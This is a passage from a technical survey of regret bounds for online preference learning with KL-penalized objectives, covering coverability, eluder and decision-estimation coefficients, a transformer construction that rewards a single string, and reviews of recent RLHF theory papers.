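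1. The loss in round $t$ is at most $1/\beta$ times the squared error of the current fit, averaged over a policy that lies between the learner's policy and the optimal one.
2. The fit has a small total squared error on the responses of all earlier policies, of order $\log(NT/\delta)$. Any two of these policies assign similar probabilities to each response, to within a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. The squared error in round $t$ is therefore at most of order $e^{2/\beta}\log(NT/\delta)/t$.
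3. Summing $1/t$ over the rounds gives $\log T$.

The second step makes the network irrelevant, because responses sampled from any earlier policy serve as data about the next policy's responses, whatever the shape of the reward function. Wang and co-authors report the same kind of result for comparisons.

Their constant is much larger than necessary. At $\beta=0.2$ it is about 110,000, compared with 28.5 for $K_\beta$. With $\log(NT/\delta)=100$, their bound therefore beats the trivial bound of $T$ only after about 210 million rounds. However, $K_\beta$ requires an estimator whose predictions are accurate in advance, while their constant holds for ordinary least squares on prompts from a fixed distribution.

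A network with a billion weights stored in 16 bits each belongs to a finite class with $\ln N\approx1.1\times10^{10}$. If we use this figure for the estimation error, the bound with $K_\beta$ at $\beta=0.2$ guarantees an average loss of 0.1 only after about three trillion rounds. Nearly all of the difficulty then comes from estimation.

#### Other penalties

An $f$-divergence averages $f(w)$ over the reference model, where $w=\pi(a)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$ and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(w)=w\log w$ gives the KL penalty. The optimistic algorithm of Wu and colleagues has logarithmic regret for every $f$ that meets a mild condition on its derivative. The constant $c_f$ is 1 for the KL penalty, below 1 for the KL penalty plus a squared term $(w-1)^2$, and at least 1 for the reversed KL divergence.

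Adding the squared term changes coverage far more than $c_f$ suggests. Under the optimal policy,

$$\log w+2w-1=\frac{r(a)-\lambda}{\beta}$$

for some $\lambda$ that depends only on the prompt. The ratios average 1 under the reference model, so at least one response has $w\le1$, which forces $\lambda\ge-\beta$. It follows that

$$w\le1+\frac{R}{2\beta}$$

for every response and every reward class. At $R/\beta=20$, this limits coverability to 11 instead of 485 million. But the policy also has much less freedom. A response that the reference model produces once in 1,000 answers can rise to at most 1.1% of answers, however good it is. Under the KL penalty with the same $\beta$, it can rise to nearly 100%.

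Wu and co-authors' second algorithm samples responses whose probability is most sensitive to errors in the reward. Its shortfall is of order $d/T$ for a model with $d$ parameters, with no eluder dimension in the bound. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large $T$, with no bound on how many comparisons that takes. The proof also differentiates with respect to the parameters, although the paper assumes a finite class. The experiments use linear rewards with 25 features and ten responses.

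#### Tilted sampling and the squared eluder coefficient

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh treat the penalized problem as one of learning to sample from $\pi_{r^\star}$ and charge the learner $\beta$ times the KL divergence from this target. This is the same regret as before. To define their *squared eluder coefficient*, take any sequence of responses $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and, for each round $t$, any two reward functions from the class. Let $h_t$ be the difference between the two functions. The coefficient is the smallest $d$ for which every such choice satisfies

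$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{h_t(a_t)^2}{\epsilon+H_t}\le d,\qquad H_t=\sum_{s<t}h_t(a_s)^2 .$$

Each term compares a disagreement at the current response with earlier disagreements between the same two functions. The theorem uses $\epsilon=1$. Multiplying the coefficient by one plus the width of the learner's confidence set gives $D$. For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions, $D$ is of order $d^2$ up to logarithmic factors.

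The bound has two branches because the learner's uncertainty can be summed in two ways. Adding up the widths of the confidence intervals gives $\sqrt{DT}$, which does not depend on the penalty. Adding up their squares gives $D/\beta$, which grows only logarithmically with $T$. With $D=100$ and a million rounds, the first is 10,000 and the second is $100/\beta$, so they are equal at $\beta=0.01$. For weaker penalties, the learner still has the square-root guarantee. The two-branch bound holds for an optimistic learner and, on average over the prior, for posterior sampling. For greedy and similar methods, the general bound has only a logarithmic branch, with an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$.

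The squared eluder coefficient can grow exponentially with dimension for neural rewards. For the biased neuron with $b=1/2$ in 100 dimensions, we can pair each of the 268,000 needles in turn with the zero function. The two functions in each pair differ by $1/2$ at that needle's response and agree at all earlier responses, so each term is $1/4$ and the coefficient is at least 67,000. In $d$ dimensions, it grows at least like $e^{d/8}/4$.

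Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh also convert bounds on the ordinary eluder dimension into bounds on their coefficient. If the eluder dimension grows like $\varepsilon^{-a}$, the coefficient is at most of order $T^{a/(a+2)}$. For the neuron, $a$ is at least $d/2$, so at $d=100$ this bound is no better than $T^{0.96}$. The generalized linear row of their table does not cover the neuron, because it requires regularity conditions on the curve that ReLU violates where it is flat. Their theorem also assumes direct reward feedback and exact sampling from the target.

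### What the penalty gives up

The bounds in $e^{R/\beta}$ hold for the biased neuron too, even though no algorithm can find its rewarded region quickly. The penalty makes the problem easier by lowering the standard that the learner has to meet. Let the reference model be uniform over directions, with $d=100$, $b=1/2$ and $\beta=0.1$. Rewards reach at most $1/2$, so $R/\beta=5$. The reference model hits the rewarded cap with probability at most one in 268,000, and the optimal policy can raise this to at most 148 in 268,000, or 0.06%. The best achievable value is

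$$\beta\log Z\le0.1\times\frac{147}{268{,}000}\approx0.00006 .$$

The reference model therefore has penalized regret of at most about 55 over a million rounds without learning anything. Its regret against the best response would be close to 500,000. The low penalized regret is correct for the stated objective, but it does not mean the learner has found what people like best.

A weaker penalty raises both the standard and the coverage bound. Suppose the policy a developer wants is 10 nats away from the reference model. The penalty lowers its value by $10\beta$, so limiting this reduction to at most 0.1 requires $\beta\le0.01$. At $\beta=0.01$ and $R=1$, the coverage bound is $e^{100}$, about $3\times10^{43}$. For a fixed $\beta$, all three coefficients are bounded for every network. But if $\beta$ has to shrink in proportion to the desired accuracy, the bounds are exponential in the inverse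 accuracy and no longer meet the standard.

In that regime, the reward class matters again. If the rewards in the class rank only a few different responses first, coverability may still be small, and XPO can then exploit this. For a class with many needles, the coverage bound no longer helps once $e^{R/\beta}$ approaches one over the probability that the reference model hits a needle.

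## Transformer reward models over whole responses

Most reward models for language are transformers. Developers usually train all the weights, and the model can score any sequence of tokens. A small transformer can reward one particular string and nothing else, so without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, finding a good response can take time exponential in its length. In that case, the decision-estimation coefficient grows in proportion to the number of possible strings.

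### A transformer that rewards a single string

Let responses have $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, and set $x_{i,v}=1$ if the $i$-th token is $v$ and 0 otherwise. For a target string $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, consider one ReLU unit:

$$f_s(a)=\max\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{L}x_{i,s_i}-(L-1),\;0\Big\}.$$

The sum is the number of positions where the response matches the target. It exceeds $L-1$ only if all $L$ positions match, so the target has reward 1 and every other string has reward 0. For the target 101, the response 101 scores $3-2=1$, while 100 scores $2-2=0$.

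A transformer with two blocks can compute this function:

1. The feed-forward layer of the first block has one hidden unit per position. If the positional code marks position $i$ with a 1 in coordinate $i$, hidden unit $i$ can add that coordinate to the indicator for token $s_i$ and subtract 1. Its output is 1 only at position $i$, and only if the token there is $s_i$.
2. The attention layer of the second block has query and key weights of zero, so it weights all positions equally. At the last position it computes the fraction of positions that match.
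3. The final feed-forward layer multiplies this fraction by $L$, subtracts $L-1$ and applies the ReLU.

The construction omits layer normalization and needs only $L$ hidden units and weights no larger than $L$. A transformer class large enough to express it contains one such function for every string of length $L$, and these $V^L$ functions form a needle class. With two tokens and length 20, there are 1,048,576 strings, but the estimation complexity of the needle class is only $\ln 1{,}048{,}576\approx13.9$.

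### How large the coefficients become

Write $N=V^L$, and let the output layer scale the needle's reward to some $h$ between 0 and 1. In the squared-error version of the DEC game, take the zero function as the learner's guess. The learner commits to a distribution over responses, and the opponent draws the target uniformly at random. The learner then plays the target with probability $1/N$, whatever distribution it chose. Every other response loses $h$ and provides no evidence, so the average payoff to the opponent is

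$$h\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)-\gamma\,\frac{h^2}{N}.$$

For $\gamma\ge(N-1)/2$, the opponent does best with $h=(N-1)/(2\gamma)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{(N-1)^2}{4N\gamma}\ \approx\ \frac{V^L}{4\gamma}.$$

For smaller $\gamma$, setting $h=1$ keeps the value of the game at about $1/2$ or more. At length 20 with two tokens, this holds for every $\gamma$ up to 524,000.

The exact value for $N$ unrelated rewards is $(N-1)/(4\gamma)$, which exceeds the lower bound by about one part in a million. Knowing that the reward comes from a transformer therefore makes almost no difference in the worst case. If the learner sees noisy rewards and the game uses the Hellinger distance, the general lower bound by Foster and colleagues gives $V^L/(48\gamma)$.

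The other coefficients grow similarly. Cycling through the needles with greedy data collection shows that the GEC is at least $2V^L$, or about 2.1 million for binary strings of length 20. Under a uniform prior and noise-free rewards, the information ratio in the first round is about 70,000 for every strategy. The transfer argument for the biased neuron also applies, so no coefficient with a regret theorem of the usual form can stay small on this class.

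Posterior sampling had the same first-round ratio in the cube example with twenty penalizing neurons, but a better strategy there could test one coordinate at a time. Here, no strategy can test tokens one at a time, because a response with 19 correct tokens earns the same reward as one with none.

As with the biased neuron, comparisons barely help. Each one tests at most two strings, so a learner needs about 262,000 comparisons on average to include a randomly chosen target. It loses 1 in each comparison until then.

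Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, prove a regret lower bound of order $\min\{\sqrt{V^LT},\,T\}$ for arbitrary rewards on token sequences by treating each of the $V^L$ sequences as a separate bandit arm. In the hard cases, one arm is slightly better than the rest, so the reward function is a constant plus a needle. Transformers can represent such functions, so the bound also holds for transformer rewards.

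Learning can be easier when many responses are optimal. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that if $s_\star$ of $K$ responses are optimal and better than the rest by $\Delta$, regret is at least of order $\Delta\cdot\min\{T,\,K/s_\star\}$. If the reward requires specific tokens at $k$ positions and ignores the rest, $K/s_\star$ is $V^k$, and $k$ may be much smaller than the length of the response. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, even three required tokens give a ratio of $1.25\times10^{14}$ for a learner that doesn't know which tokens are likely.

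### How weak the penalty must be for a needle to matter

Suppose the reference model is uniform over the $N$ strings and the target has reward $R$. Under the penalized objective, the optimal policy produces the target with probability

$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{e^{R/\beta}+N-1}.$$

This reaches one half when $R/\beta=\ln(N-1)$, which is almost exactly $L\ln V$. The coverage bound $e^{R/\beta}$ reaches $V^L$ at the same point. For the $2^{20}$ binary strings:

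| $R/\beta$ | Probability of the target under the optimal policy | Coverage bound | Exact coverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.014% | 148 | 148 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 22,000 | 21,600 |
| 13.86 | 50% | 1.05 million | 524,000 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 485 million | 1.05 million |

The exact coverability of this class is $N$ times the probability in the second column, so a penalty can keep coverability small only by making the optimal policy rarely produce the target. The threshold for $\beta$ also falls as responses get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of length 100, $L\ln V$ is about 1,082, so the optimal policy produces the target half the time only if $\beta$ is below about $0.0009R$.

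The threshold changes for a trained language model, which is far from uniform. If the reference model produces the target with a small probability $q$, the target gets half the optimal policy's probability at $R/\beta\approx\ln(1/q)$. This threshold is 100 for a 100-token answer with an average probability of $1/e$ per token, but only about 14 for an answer that the model produces once in a million attempts. Pre-training can make the search much shorter, but only for responses that are already fairly likely under the reference model.

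### Classes verified in preference-learning theory

Many regret theorems apply to any reward class with a small exploration coefficient. They would cover transformers if someone bounded the coefficient for a useful class of transformer reward models, but almost all the cases verified in recent papers are linear in fixed features.

Feng and Fu (2025) analyse posterior sampling when people compare whole trajectories of $H$ steps, in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*. Their regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{dT\beta_{\mathcal G}}$, where $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension and $\beta_{\mathcal G}$ measures how hard estimation is. Before applying the theorem, the learner has to enlarge its function class to include every average that a posterior might produce. A linear class stays linear when enlarged this way, so the bound is useful for linear classes.

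Feng and Fu acknowledge that regret may grow linearly for finite classes. After $T$ comparisons there are $2^T$ possible sequences of outcomes, each with its own posterior, so the logarithm of the covering number can be as large as $T\ln2$, or about 693,000 after a million comparisons. A transformer whose weights have a fixed number of bits belongs to a finite class, so this case would apply to it. Feng and Fu leave other classes to future work.

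Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, use the GEC for a learner that observes numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Their algorithm jointly chooses a policy and a value function to maximize the predicted value minus a penalty for fitting past data badly. They prove regret of order $dH^2\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. For general classes, their theorem assumes a small GEC. They verify this assumption for the linear case and cite Zhong and colleagues for others, such as linear mixtures and problems with a small Bellman eluder dimension. They mention transformers as motivation but do not bound the GEC for any neural class.

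*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) adds an unknown constant to every reward function, since comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension remains of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For any other class with eluder dimension $D$ at scale $\varepsilon/2$, the paper bounds the dimension after adding the constant by order $HD^{1.5}/\varepsilon$. This bound is useful only if $D$ is already small.

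*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) models the probability that one response beats another as depending on $\phi(a)^\top\Theta\,\phi(a')$ for an unknown matrix $\Theta$, a form that can also represent cyclic preferences. This form is linear in the products of the two responses' features, so the elliptical-potential argument still bounds the eluder dimension. However, the features must stay fixed, and 4,096 features per response give 16.8 million products.

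| Work | Coefficient | Classes verified |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Fu | Bellman eluder dimension | linear action values |
| Yang and colleagues | GEC | linear decision processes |
| *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* | eluder dimension | linear rewards |
| *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* | eluder dimension | bilinear preferences on fixed features |

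*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for penalized objectives, but they don't verify their theorems' conditions for any neural class either.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) gives a bound of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{T\log K(\varepsilon)}$ on regret averaged over the prior, where $K(\varepsilon)$ is related to the covering number of the environment. The bound has no separate exploration coefficient, so something else in the theorem has to account for the regret incurred by exploring.

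The needle class shows why. With one step per episode and $K$ as just the number of reward functions, the formula gives about 2,700 times a constant after 524,288 comparisons on the binary strings, but every learner's expected regret is at least about 262,000. The gap widens as the strings get longer. Either $K(\varepsilon)$ counts much more than reward functions, or the hidden constant is large, or the theorem's assumptions exclude the needle class.

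Nobody seems to have published a bound on the eluder dimension, GEC or DEC of an attention layer. The class of unrestricted transformers cannot have a small bound because it contains the needle functions, but a restricted class might. A useful result would not have to reduce attention to a linear model, since the parity functions that Li and colleagues studied are far from linear and still have a small eluder dimension.

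### Limits on norms and margins

One possible restriction is to keep the weights small. If we rescale the one-hot vector of each response to length 1, the needle $f_s$ becomes a biased neuron with bias $1-1/L$ and a weight vector of length $L$. Limiting the weight vector to length 1 reduces the target's reward from 1 to $1/L$, or 0.05 for strings of length 20. This reduces how much a learner can lose per round but doesn't make the target easier to find.

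A looser limit permits needles that cover more than one string. Take binary strings of length 400, and require that changing one token never changes the reward by more than 0.01. With $m$ the number of matching tokens, the reward

$$\max\Big\{\frac{m-300}{100},\,0\Big\}$$

meets this condition and equals 1 at the target. But a fixed response matches about 200 tokens of a random target, and it matches more than 300 for at most one target in $5\times10^{21}$. The DEC therefore stays above $1/2$ until $\gamma$ is more than $10^{21}$. Smoothness helps only if the reward starts to rise near the responses that the learner would try first.

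A margin condition, such as requiring the best response to beat every other response by a fixed amount, does not exclude needles either. The single-string needle has the largest margin possible for rewards in $[0,1]$. A margin doesn't help the learner find the best response, though it makes that response easy to recognize once found.

### Pre-trained features

Freezing the network below the output layer excludes most needles. The $V^L$ needles, one per string, are linearly independent, so a linear head on $d$ features can represent at most $d$ of them. With 4,096 features, it can represent at most 4,096 needles. The linear bounds on the three coefficients then apply if some linear head reproduces the true rewards.

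Fine-tuning all the weights of a pre-trained network gives no such guarantee, because the starting point does not change what the network can represent. A guarantee also requires the learner to keep the weights close to their starting values. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) analyses this regime for binary outcomes. Its regret proof applies a sigmoid to a linear score whose fixed features are the network's gradient at its initial weights, as in the earlier analysis of very wide networks. If the network has more weights than there are strings, these features may still represent every needle, in which case a useful bound needs a small effective dimension or a limit on how far the weights move.

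### Credit for each correct token

The most effective restriction is to reward near matches. If the reward is $m/L$, the fraction of tokens that match, it is linear in $L(V-1)+1$ features. Binary strings of length 20 have 21 features, so the DEC is at most $21/(4\gamma)$, compared with about $1{,}048{,}576/(4\gamma)$ for the needles.

Partial credit also helps when a large part of the reward depends on a perfect match. Suppose half the reward is spread evenly over the 20 tokens and the other half is a bonus for matching the whole target. Each correct token is then worth 0.025. If the learner plays random strings and observes rewards with noise of standard deviation 0.5, it can estimate the value of all 20 tokens from the same data. After 14,400 rounds, it identifies the whole target with probability about 97%. At length 40, about 57,600 rounds give similar reliability, although there are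 now $10^{12}$ strings.

This calculation requires each token's credit to be independent of the others. In writing or mathematics, a word's value usually depends on what came before it, so two groups have studied rewards that give credit for a good beginning.

Shin and colleagues assume that adding the same token to two prefixes of equal length never increases the difference between their rewards. For prefixes $y$ and $z$ and any token $\tau$,

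$$|u(y\tau)-u(z\tau)|\le|u(y)-u(z)|.$$

A needle that gives no reward to unfinished strings violates this condition. A correct prefix missing only the last token earns 0, as does any other prefix of that length, but adding the right last token creates a difference of 1.

They also assume that, where a response first departs from the best one, the two prefixes differ in reward by at most order $1/\sqrt T$. Together the two assumptions are very strong, because they imply that every response one token away from the best is almost as good. The prefixes ending at the changed token differ by at most order $1/\sqrt T$, and adding the same remaining tokens cannot increase the difference. The assumptions therefore fail for a calculation that one wrong digit would spoil.

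Under a variant of these assumptions, Shin and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $VLT^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$ for a single repeated prompt. The algorithm tries every possible next token several times, keeps the best and moves on to the next position. Ignoring the logarithm and constants, the bound falls below $T$ after about 64,000 rounds for binary strings of length 20, and after about $10^{20}$ rounds for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and length 100.

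If prompts vary, they also assume linear features and one more technical condition, and obtain regret of order $L\sqrt{dT\log T}$. Linear features alone are not enough in their protocol, where the learner must commit to one token at a time, and they give a lower bound of order $T(1-2^{-(L-2)})$ for that case. The earlier linear bounds seem to avoid this problem because the learner can compare the features of all complete responses before choosing one.

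To test the main assumption, Shin and colleagues measured distances between embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the TruthfulQA and HH-RLHF data sets. The average distance between two texts tended to fall as they shared more tokens at the end. This supports the assumption only weakly, because they reported average distances between embeddings, whereas the assumption concerns rewards and must hold for every pair of prefixes.

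### A transformer that learns level by level

*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026) proves what seems to be the only regret bound in this area for a learner that uses a transformer. The paper treats each response as an infinite string of bits and maps it to a point in a $d$-dimensional cube. Responses that share a prefix lie in the same subcube, which is smaller for longer prefixes.

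The reward is a sum of levels. The first level is a smooth function on the whole cube. The second adds another smooth function, but only inside a small cube around the maximum of the first, and so on. The weight of level $i$ falls like $i^{-q}$ for some $q>1$. Writing a mathematical proof can be similar, because one may have to find the right theorem before the next difficulty becomes visible.

The learner asks for the reward of a prefix and receives, with noise, the average reward of its random completions. Each iteration has three steps:

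1. The learner generates responses from its current policy. It stops at the first prefix that the policy considers unlikely and asks for its reward. If there is no such prefix, it extends the response slightly and asks about the longer prefix.
2. It fits a transformer to the new data by least squares.
3. It updates its estimated rewards and shifts the policy towards the prefixes that now look better.

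Measuring level $i$ takes about $i^{2q}$ queries, because its weight is only $i^{-q}$. Reaching level $k$ therefore takes about $k^{2q+1}$ queries in total, while the levels beyond it are worth only about $k^{-(q-1)}$. With no penalty or a weak one, and a fixed number of prompts, the final policy's average loss after $n$ queries is of order

$$n^{-(q-1)/(2q+1)},$$

up to logarithms. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve the exponent. At $q=2$, reaching level 10 takes on the order of 100,000 queries and leaves a loss of about 0.1.

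A learner that always samples from a uniform reference model does much worse, because it almost never reaches the deeper cubes. At $q=2$, its loss falls only as $1/\log n$. Ignoring constants, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes about $10^{10}$ queries with the changing policy and $10^{43}$ with the fixed one.

The KL penalty also matters less for these rewards. With penalty $\beta$, the learner needs to explore only down to levels of weight $\beta$. At $q=2$ and $\beta=0.01$, this takes on the order of 100,000 queries per prompt, whereas the general coverage bound is $e^{100}$.

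These guarantees rely on an assumption about the true reward, since the transformer itself may be able to represent needles. They still limit the localized DEC of the hierarchical reward class. With $q=2$ and a fixed number of prompts, a learner can explore for $T^{5/6}$ rounds and then follow the policy it has found. Its regret is of order $T^{5/6}$, so the localized DEC is at most of order $\gamma^{-1/5}$, up to logarithms. This rate falls too slowly to count as bounded, but it rules out exponential growth with response length.

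The dependence on the embedding dimension $d$ remains exponential. The class includes rewards whose first level is a single smooth bump of radius $1/8$, which covers at most a fraction $4^{-d}$ of the cube. Finding the bump from noisy observations takes at least on the order of $4^d$ queries, or about $10^{12}$ at $d=20$. The published rates include this exponential dependence in a constant.

The theorem also treats the rewards for different prompts as unrelated, so the learner has to search separately for each prompt. Its upper bound requires at least $M^{2+d/(2\alpha)}$ queries for $M$ prompts, where $\alpha$ measures the reward's smoothness. With $d=2$, $\alpha=1$ and 1,000 prompts, that is a billion queries. Nishikawa and Suzuki assume that the learner can fit the transformer and sample from its policy exactly, and they leave experiments to future work. Their analysis uses numerical rewards,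 and nobody seems to have extended it to comparisons.
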